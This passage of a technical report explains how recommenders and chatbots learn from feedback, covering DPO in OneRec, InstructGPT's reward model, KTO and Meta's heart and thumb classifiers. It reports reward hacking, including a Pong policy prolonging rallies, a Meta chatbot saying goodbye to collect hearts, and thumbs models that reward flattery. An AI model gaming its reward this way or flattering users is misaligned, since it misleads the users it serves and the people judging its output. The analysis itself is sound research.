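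People differ in their viewing habits as well. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares each viewing time with what is usual for that user and for that video, then combines the two comparisons into a single label. A minute from someone who usually leaves after ten seconds therefore counts for more than a minute from someone who watches everything to the end. Koren's user and film offsets served the same purpose for star ratings.

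*Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes a model that predicts viewing time directly instead of a yes-or-no label. Its loss comes from the Tweedie family of probability distributions, which suits data with many zeros and a wide spread of positive values. In a live test, the model increased viewing time and revenue, as its developers intended.

### Satisfaction as a separate target

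None of these fixes accounts for time that people later regret spending. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking model for a large video platform that predicts several user reactions at once. Some targets measure engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and others measure satisfaction, such as likes. Zhao and colleagues argued that no one kind of behaviour reflects what a video is worth to the user, so the system combines the predictions into a final score, using weights that engineers have to choose, as at Twitter.

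These targets can conflict, because a video may hold people's attention without pleasing them. Training a separate network for each target would take a lot of computation, while using one network for all of them can make some predictions worse. Zhao and colleagues used a *mixture of experts*, in which all the targets share a set of small networks called experts. Each target has its own gate, which learns how much weight to give each expert. The model can then use mostly the same experts to predict clicks and viewing time, and a different mix to predict likes.

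A small separate part of the model accounts for position bias, as in the two-tower models used in search. It should therefore have the same weakness when the system rarely shows similar videos in different positions.

YouTube has also described a measure it calls "valued watchtime", which uses star ratings again, this time to help decide which viewing counts. It asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model on their answers to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

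The surveys reintroduce the problem of missing ratings, since people who enjoyed a video may be more likely to answer. But they can show differences in opinion between videos with the same viewing time. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, said in an interview reported by PPC Land, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

### Preference optimisation in recommenders

BPR and reward models use the same loss, which was developed independently for each, but some recent recommenders use training methods taken directly from language models. These *generative recommenders* produce a list of items one after another, much as a language model produces words. They first learn to predict the next item from past behaviour, which teaches them to imitate what people watched, including videos those people did not much like.

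Kuaishou's *OneRec* (2025) adds *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method developed for language models. DPO takes two outputs, one preferred to the other, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model. Its loss is

−ln σ(β × [ln(new / old probability of the preferred output) − ln(new / old probability of the other)])

where β controls how far the model moves from the old copy. This is BPR's loss with a different score. BPR compares two items' scores, while DPO compares how much the model has changed the probabilities of two outputs. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred list and halved that of the other, and β is 0.1, the difference inside σ is about 0.14 and the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

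DPO needs pairs, but a Kuaishou user sees only one list at a time and never chooses between two. OneRec therefore generates several lists for the same user, scores them with a reward model trained on users' past behaviour, and pairs a high-scoring list with a low-scoring one. The user may have seen neither list, whereas BPR pairs an item the user chose with one they may never have seen.

In offline tests, using DPO for only 1% of the training raised the maximum session watch time by 4.04% and the maximum probability of a like by 5.43%, compared with the same model without it. Some versions of DPO that chose pairs differently did worse than no DPO at all. These figures estimate how users would respond to lists that the model generated, so they aren't comparable with the much smaller live gains that Zhan and colleagues reported. DPO added no new human judgements, so if the reward model overvalues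 long videos, the pairs will teach the recommender to do so too.

Recommenders also change while their users' reactions are still coming in. *TAGR* (2026), which concerns advertising in live streams, reports that existing methods either learn from feedback on an earlier version of the model or become unstable when they update continuously. It instead uses *on-policy data*, meaning outputs from the version of the model being updated. At intervals, the current model produces a group of candidates and learns from how each one's reward compares with the rest of the group. If three candidates earn rewards of 3, 5 and 7, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely, and barely changes the second. Between these rounds, the model trains on predicting the next item from the logs, which keeps it close to users' recorded behaviour.

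## Paid comparisons and the InstructGPT reward model

The labels so far came from people who were searching, listening or watching for their own reasons. AI companies also pay people to compare chatbot responses, and train a *reward model* to predict which response those people would prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains a language model to write responses that score well on the reward model. The reward model's loss is the same as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking, but here someone has read both responses and chosen between them.

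### From search rankings to video clips

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to improve a search engine while people were using it. They could mix two rankings in one list, as Striver did, and see which got more clicks, but they could not measure how useful either ranking was to a searcher. In an ordinary *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a program chooses one option and receives a numerical reward. In the *duelling bandits* problem, it chooses two options and learns only which one won. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* recommends this kind of feedback for qualities with no natural scale, such as the taste of food.

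Yue and Joachims assumed that every ranking method has a hidden value, and that

probability that A beats B = σ(value of A − value of B)

where σ can be the usual formula for turning a score into a probability. Their program takes the current feature weights, changes them slightly in a random direction, and runs the two versions against each other on the next query. If the changed version wins, the program moves the weights a little in that direction. Under certain assumptions, including a single best setting, they proved that the average shortfall from the best method shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is a slow one, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries. They tested the program only in simulations, the most realistic of which used real queries and invented users whose choices depended on relevance grades.

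Robotics researchers also needed to learn from comparisons, because they often could not write a formula for good behaviour. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a robot demonstrates a behaviour and an expert judges whether it beats the best one so far. The program scores each demonstration and tries to put the better one at least 1 point ahead, which is the same optimisation problem as Joachims's ranking SVM. Akrour and colleagues adapted their criterion for choosing the next demonstration from research on online recommendation. In simulations, a couple of dozen judgements were enough to learn a competent *policy*, or rule for choosing actions.

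Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, followed the same basic approach with neural networks. Their method shares ideas with duelling bandits, though they do not cite Yue and Joachims. Contractors read a short description of a task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare.

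The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward, and the clip's score is the sum. The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another is σ of the difference between their scores. This is the *Bradley-Terry model* from 1952. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming people choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then stays between 5% and 95%, so one wrong answer can't add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Without this allowance, the loss for a wrong answer keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens.

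The duelling bandits method uses each comparison once, to decide whether to move the weights, and then discards it. Christiano and colleagues kept their comparisons and used them to train a reward model that could judge far more behaviour than people had time to watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. In simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour.

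The comparisons had to continue as the policy changed. In tests with simulated judges, collecting all the comparisons at the start left gaps in the reward model. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

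Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when giving scores. In the robotics tasks, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on the true numerical scores, but in the Atari games neither was consistently better.

### Forty labellers and their rankings

OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow instructions because it had learned only to continue text from the internet. The researchers called the result InstructGPT and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that checked, among other things, how well applicants recognised sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of the contractors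 were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate labellers' written responses to about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the models' responses from best to worst.

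A labeller saw between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K* × (*K* − 1) / 2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit, with the loss

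average over the pairs in a ranking of −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other response)

Taking the average also gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four. Bayesian Personalized Ranking makes no such adjustment, so customers who buy more have more influence on it.

If one response scores 1 point more than another, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The probability rises to about 88% for a 2-point gap and 95% for a 3-point gap.

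The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who produced none and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers it had trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by those in the held-out group, compared with 50% for random guessing.

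Disagreement between labellers limits how high these figures could go. If labellers are interchangeable and each picks the majority's choice with probability *q* on every pair, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The measured agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that *q* is about 0.84, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single label 84% of the time. But if 45% of pairs have an obvious winner and the other 55% are coin tosses, labellers agree 72.5% of the time, close to the measured rate, and even a perfect model can't match a single label more often than that. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been close to its limit or more than ten points short of it.

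The labels also reflected the researchers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this made InstructGPT's answers too hedged. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model's answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately.

### Training against the reward model

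In the reinforcement-learning step, the policy is the language model itself. It writes a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is

score − β × ln(probability of the response under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

where β sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose that a response scores 2, β is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write that response. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 1.7. If the new model is a million times as likely to write it, the penalty is about 1.4 and only 0.6 is left.

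The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because the reward model was trained on the kinds of response labellers ranked, and its scores for other kinds may be badly wrong. This makes reward hacking harder, but it does not correct mistakes in the reward model. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, such as translation. The team reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

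Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the original group's quirks. But these labellers came from the same agencies as the original group, and they were not the customers who had written the prompts.

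### What the three pairwise losses share

The table compares the loss for one pair in the ranking SVM that Joachims trained on clicks, in the method of Rendle and colleagues, and in InstructGPT's reward model.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the winner | Ranking SVM | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
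| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are identical because the function is the same. The ranking SVM does not predict probabilities, but its loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores. All three methods form pairs within a single context, which is a query for Joachims, a customer for Rendle and colleagues, and a prompt for InstructGPT.

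The three models compute scores differently. The ranking SVM added up weighted features, Rendle and colleagues multiplied short lists of factors, and InstructGPT's reward model was a neural network with 6 billion parameters. The pairs also come from different sources. Joachims inferred them from clicks and skips, while Rendle and colleagues paired a purchase with an item that the customer may never have seen. The loss treats such guesses the same as the choice of a labeller who read both responses.

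### Why a constant cancels in pairs but not in thumbs

Suppose that we add the same amount *h* to the score of every response to one prompt. For any pair of those responses,

(score of the preferred response + *h*) − (score of the other response + *h*) = score of the preferred response − score of the other response

so the loss does not change, whatever *h* is. The value of *h* can also differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't show whether the responses to one prompt are better overall than the responses to another. Christiano and colleagues described the position of the rewards as "underdetermined" and rescaled them to average zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own responses averaged zero, which sets the overall level but not the level for each prompt.

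The best policy does not depend on *h* either. With the drift penalty, the ideal model writes each response with a probability proportional to

its probability under the starting model × e^(score / β)

Adding *h* multiplies this by the same factor, e^(*h* / β), for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

A thumb labels one response, so an *h* added to its score *s* does not cancel. The usual loss is −ln σ(*s*) for a thumbs up and −ln σ(−*s*) for a thumbs down. If *s* is 0, both losses are 0.69. Adding an *h* of 2 lowers the loss for a thumbs up to 0.13 and raises the loss for a thumbs down to 2.13. Training therefore moves the scores for each kind of prompt to the level that best fits its share of thumbs up.

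Suppose users approve of 92% of good birthday poems and 82% of mediocre ones, but only 50% of good code fixes and 27% of poor ones. A model trained on thumbs would fit these rates with scores of about 2.5, 1.5, 0 and −1. The better response scores about 1 point higher in both cases, so a model trained on comparisons could learn the same gap for each. The model trained on thumbs also learns that users rate poems more generously, so it scores a mediocre poem above a good code fix.

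This does no harm if engineers use the scores only to rank responses to the same prompt. But if they keep every response that scores above 1 as a training example, they will keep the mediocre poems and discard the good fixes. The scores may also misrank responses to the same prompt, because users usually see one response at a time and the model has few direct comparisons to learn from. If poems tend to be cheerful and code fixes terse, the model may link approval to cheerfulness and score a cheerful code fix too highly.

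The level of approval can also be useful. Low approval for code may mean that the chatbot is bad at coding, which a comparison between two bad fixes would not show.

### KTO and labels without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a way to train a language model on responses labelled simply good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), the pairwise method that Kuaishou borrowed for OneRec, KTO has no separate reward model. Its implied reward for a response is

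*r* = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

and, with the default weights, its loss is

- 1 − σ(β × (*r* − *z*)) for a good response
- 1 − σ(β × (*z* − *r*)) for a bad one

The reference point *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response and averaging *r* over the pairs. If training makes responses more likely indiscriminately, *z* rises too and the loss on good responses barely falls.

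The loss flattens when *r* is far from *z*, which limits the damage from wrong labels. If β × (*r* − *z*) is −5 for a response labelled good, the logarithmic loss has a large gradient that raises the response's probability. KTO's gradient is less than 1% as large, as if the label were probably wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the model needs to learn from. If there are ten bad labels for every good one, they recommend giving each good label 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

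KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did better after the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons with reference responses and the DPO model won 60%, each with a margin of error of almost four points.

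Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice for feedback that is already in good-or-bad form, but their own labels came mostly from academic comparison datasets, where they labelled each winner good and each loser bad. A response labelled bad in this way had lost to another, but might have pleased a user who saw it alone. Splitting pairs also gives every prompt as many good labels as bad ones, so the experiments didn't test what happens when some prompts get more generous ratings than others. And the researchers discarded labels at random, whereas users choose when to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

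KTO's reference point does not correct for generosity, because every prompt in a batch shares it. A separate reward model can absorb generosity, but a model trained directly on thumbs can't, because the probabilities it gives to all possible responses to a prompt have to add up to 1. KTO therefore makes the poems the chatbot already writes more likely if most thumbs on poems are up, and makes its code fixes less likely if most thumbs on code are down, without showing what a good fix would look like.

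Ethayarajh and colleagues, however, proved that adding a prompt-specific constant to the rewards changes how much people value the responses if the reference point stays fixed, even though the preferences and the best policy stay the same. Comparisons therefore miss a difference in value that good-or-bad labels might capture. This is an advantage for thumbs if approval varies between prompts because the responses differ in quality, but a disadvantage if it varies because users differ in generosity, and the thumbs alone don't show which is the case.

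In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, a theoretical study of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) proved that the pointwise losses for a good and a bad response to the same prompt always add up to more than the pairwise loss. Reducing the pointwise total therefore lowers the upper bound on the pairwise loss. If the good response scores 2.5 and the bad one 1.5, the pointwise total is 1.78 and the pairwise loss is 0.31. Subtracting 2 from both scores reduces the total to 0.95 and leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. Their method shifts scores in a similar way, but by the same amount across the whole dataset.

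The argument assumes that thumbs up and thumbs down come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that if a chatbot writes well and codes badly, the thumbs up will come mostly from writing prompts and the thumbs down mostly from coding. They therefore multiply the loss on each thumbs down by

probability of a thumbs up on that prompt / probability of a thumbs down on it

Suppose writing gets 90 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, while coding gets 30 up and 70 down. Weighting each thumbs down by 9 for writing and 3/7 for coding brings the thumbs-down totals to 90 and 30, so thumbs up and thumbs down have the same mix of prompts. For a model whose scores can take any value, this amounts to subtracting the normal level of approval for each kind of prompt, much as Koren subtracted user offsets. A piece of writing with 90% approval would score 0, and a code fix with 50% approval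 would score about 0.85. The drawback is that writing now has three times the total weight of coding, so the model learns less from coding, where it performs worse.

In tests by Jung and colleagues, KTO improved on the starting model only about half as much as DPO did on a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Their own method performed best on thumbs data, but they had made the thumbs from helpfulness scores, counting a 5 as up and anything lower as down. KTO accepts thumbs-style data, but neither team tested it on thumbs from a chatbot's own users.

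### What labellers see and what users know

A labeller who ranks four responses has seen the alternatives, whereas a user who gives a thumbs up has usually seen only one response and may not realise that the chatbot could have done better. Labellers also have instructions about what to value, while a user's rating might reflect accuracy, tone or length.

Labellers also had to give a judgement unless the task was very unclear or they lacked the expertise. They could not skip a prompt just because the responses were unremarkable. This removes most of the selection bias found in volunteered ratings, but the prompts themselves were still a selective sample. InstructGPT's prompts came from customers OpenAI admitted from a waiting list, and the first people on that list were its own employees.

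Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and could not see where the response would appear. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to shorten a letter to a landlord. A labeller can judge whether the new letter is clear and polite, but only the tenant knows whether it leaves out the fact the landlord keeps disputing. Not knowing what the user needed may also help explain why assessors' grades differed from searchers' thumb ratings in Microsoft's study of search results.

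Paying for judgements also makes them scarce. Because of the cost, most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller, so the researchers could not see which individual pairs people would have disagreed about. The researchers also put helpfulness first when collecting training data but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the evaluation.

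### Where rewards come from in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine human comparisons with other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on signals for whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the company's published rules for its models. As with Twitter's ranking code, engineers have to decide how much weight to give each signal.

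In mathematics and programming, a *verifiable reward* comes from checking an answer or running a test, without a judge. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this is hard to apply to tasks without a clear right answer. A language model can also do the labeller's job, which avoids the cost of human labels. Since 2025, many researchers have used *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about interactions and 2 for plain language. A response that names the right drug in plain language but doesn't warn about interactions would get 7 out of 10.

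*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) considers verifiable rewards cheaper and less subjective than rubrics for mathematics and code. It considers rubrics most useful for things like partial credit, safety and the quality of an explanation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of the judging model.

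A rubric score is a pointwise label, so an easy rubric raises the scores of all responses to its prompt. Some training methods cancel this out. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, as TAGR does with advertisements.

Comparisons also help train some newer judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one model that writes rubrics and another, the judge, that applies them. Both are trained on pairs of responses with a known preference, and receive a reward of 1 when the judge picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward for Meta's social chatbots. They gave users' reactions a supporting role because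 the reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

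## Heart and thumb reactions at Meta

Two reports from Meta cover reactions that a chatbot's users gave voluntarily, which the tests of KTO lacked. One team trained a reward model on heart reactions and used it to change how a chatbot writes. Another team built similar models for thumbs, found faults in them, and limited what the models could influence.

### One heart per thousand responses

Users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, can press and hold a response and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict how likely a response is to get a heart. They describe hearts as implicit feedback, but by this report's definition a heart is as explicit as a like.

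A response gets the label 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. The classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, takes as input up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the response. It is trained with the usual logarithmic loss for yes-or-no labels.

A response without a heart therefore counts as a negative, even though most people who didn't give one probably hadn't considered it. Suppose users love 5% of responses but give a heart to only one in fifty of those. The heart rate is then 0.1%, and for every loved response labelled 1, another 49 are labelled 0. This does little harm if the one-in-fifty chance is the same for all loved responses. A kind of response that twice as many people love still gets twice as many hearts, so the classifier ranks responses in the right order. The order goes wrong if people are more willing to press the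 button at some moments than at others.

The researchers also considered thumbs, whether the user kept talking, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link, they used retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot, and controlled for how many prompts and image requests the person had made on the first day.

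Newcomers who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. If half of all newcomers stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. These are only correlations, and people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return, so training it to collect more hearts would not necessarily bring more people back.

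### What resampling does to the predictions

Only about 1,000 of a million randomly chosen responses would have hearts. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10%, so 100,000 of their million training examples had hearts.

This changes what the predicted probabilities mean. In ordinary traffic, the odds of a heart are 1 to 999. In the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the sampling is otherwise random, it multiplies the odds by 111 for every kind of response, and the classifier learns these inflated odds. To recover the real ones, an engineer can use

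real odds = predicted odds / 111

| Classifier's prediction | Real probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

Resampling adds ln 111, or about 4.7, to each response's score before the classifier turns it into a probability. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so engineers can choose the best of several without correcting anything. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that advertisers bid and pay for measurable user responses such as clicks. An advertising system would therefore have to correct the probability, because a bid based on the inflated one would be far too high.

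Averages need more care, because the correction doesn't scale all predictions equally. For small predictions, it amounts to dividing by about 111, so when a prediction rises by a tenth, the real chance of a heart also rises by about a tenth. But when a prediction rises from 50% to 60%, an increase of a fifth, the real chance rises by about half.

### Predicting hearts before a release

The researchers tested the classifier on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. It scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

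A more practical test used ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's predictions for its responses. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured when it tried the versions on users. Meta could therefore use the classifier to reject a version that would earn fewer hearts before any user saw it. But ten versions are a small sample, and Meta hadn't trained any of them to earn hearts. A version trained to score well on the classifier might learn to give responses that the classifier overrates.

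Han and colleagues found that several other user signals were also predictable in this way. They warn that prediction is much harder for signals that depend little on any one response or take a long time to appear, such as retention, which was their reason for choosing hearts.

The Meta researchers also tested whether a model trained on labels for single responses can choose between two responses to the same prompt. They took a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But this test had the same limit as KTO's, because labels made from comparisons are balanced, while hearts are much more common in some kinds of conversation than in others.

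### Three versions with more and less weight on hearts

To test the hearts as a reward, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three learned from a helpfulness model, weighted 0.7, and a safety model, weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. The heart classifier had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

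Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four responses, and the reward model scored them. Training then made the highest-scoring response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because all four responses answered the same prompt, users' general tendency to give hearts to that kind of prompt could not affect the choice. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

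| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Classifier's average prediction | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the baseline rate, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would add roughly 100 and the aggressive version roughly 280. Han and colleagues put the moderate version's gain between 0.7% and 18.7%, and the aggressive version's between 18.7% and 37.4%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider, and the moderate version's gain might not be statistically significant under a stricter test.

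The classifier's average prediction rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures lie within those margins. So the classifier still predicted hearts reasonably well after the chat model had been trained against it. Users did give the aggressive version more hearts, so what went wrong later can't be explained only by the model fooling the classifier.

The report describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but the score is learned from pairs, so its zero point is arbitrary and percentages mean little. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret. If they were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the moderate version's response to the baseline's about 48% of the time, and the aggressive version's about 44% of the time. The aggressive version's loss is noticeable for a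 model that most people use to get things done.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of responses hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People using the chatbot for these purposes may have preferred the warmer tone, but people asking for help with tasks such as spreadsheets got it too.

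### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often heart the last message of a conversation they feel good about. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average response, and the classifier learned this pattern. The chat model could then raise its reward by writing closing messages, whether or not the conversation was over.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. The researchers saw this repetition only in the aggressive version and mostly after unclear prompts.

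The simple model of clicks in web search has a counterpart for hearts:

probability of a heart = (probability of reacting at that moment) × (probability that the user loves the response)

People are more likely to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. In search, engineers can divide clicks by the propensity, which is the probability that a user looks at a result, because rewording a page doesn't change how many people look at the fifth result. But a chatbot can make a heart more likely by writing a farewell.

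Engineers could try giving less weight to hearts on closing messages. If people are twice as likely to react at the end, each of those hearts would count half as much. But the doubled rate may partly reflect conversations that went well, and the hearts alone don't show how much. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the rewards. The helpfulness model should not penalize a goodbye when the user is leaving, but should give it a lower score when the user has just arrived. They left this for future work and kept the weight on hearts low in the meantime.

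Banning the word "bye" would achieve little. The aggressive version used it in about 2.1 percentage points more of its responses than the baseline. If each of these extra responses was twice as likely to get a heart, they would add about 2% to the heart rate, out of a gain of 28%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone and farewells that don't contain the word.

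Some of the repetition may also have a cause outside the reward. In work on Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because chat models copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. A chatbot that has said goodbye once may repeat it for the same reason.

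### Refusals and facts

People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request, even when it was right to refuse. This bias, which also affects labels taken from written replies, led the heart classifier to give some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the examples responsible, but this barely helped. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. This only partly worked, since both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often than the baseline.

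The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. When the researchers read the hearted responses, they found many factual answers that users had apparently taken to be correct. But people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a confident wrong answer can please them as much as a correct one. They are also unlikely to remove a heart if they later learn the answer was wrong. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

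### Four faults in models that predict thumbs

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project covers a different product, AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues' main reward came from a preference model trained on comparisons that people were paid to make. They also built models to predict five things a user might do after a response: continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write feedback. As with the hearts at Meta AI, the label was 0 when the user did not react.

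They ended up using only the models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, which were the most reliable. In a small study, these two models mostly agreed with the preference model about which version of the chatbot was better. The two models still had faults that made them unsafe to use as direct rewards.

Feedback can come late in a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a restaurant, the chatbot asks which part of town, and the user's answer lets it suggest a good place. Users tend to give the suggestion a thumbs up and leave the question without a reaction, so the suggestion is labelled 1 and the question 0. A model trained on such labels favours a long answer based on a guess over a short clarifying question.

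Thumbs up, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where chatbots tend to flatter users with thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to score flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to roll back an update to ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative labels differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict thumbs fairly well by identifying the use, without evaluating the response. Suppose the two uses are equally common, and users give a thumbs up to 4% of role-play responses and 1% of images. A model that scores responses only by their use, with ties broken at random, would rank a response with a thumbs up above one without it 65% of the time. Hearts are also concentrated in a few uses, so some of the heart classifier's 85% may have come from such shortcuts.

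A user who has been happy for ten messages will probably give a thumbs up whatever the chatbot writes next, so the models relied too much on the mood of the earlier conversation and too little on the latest response.

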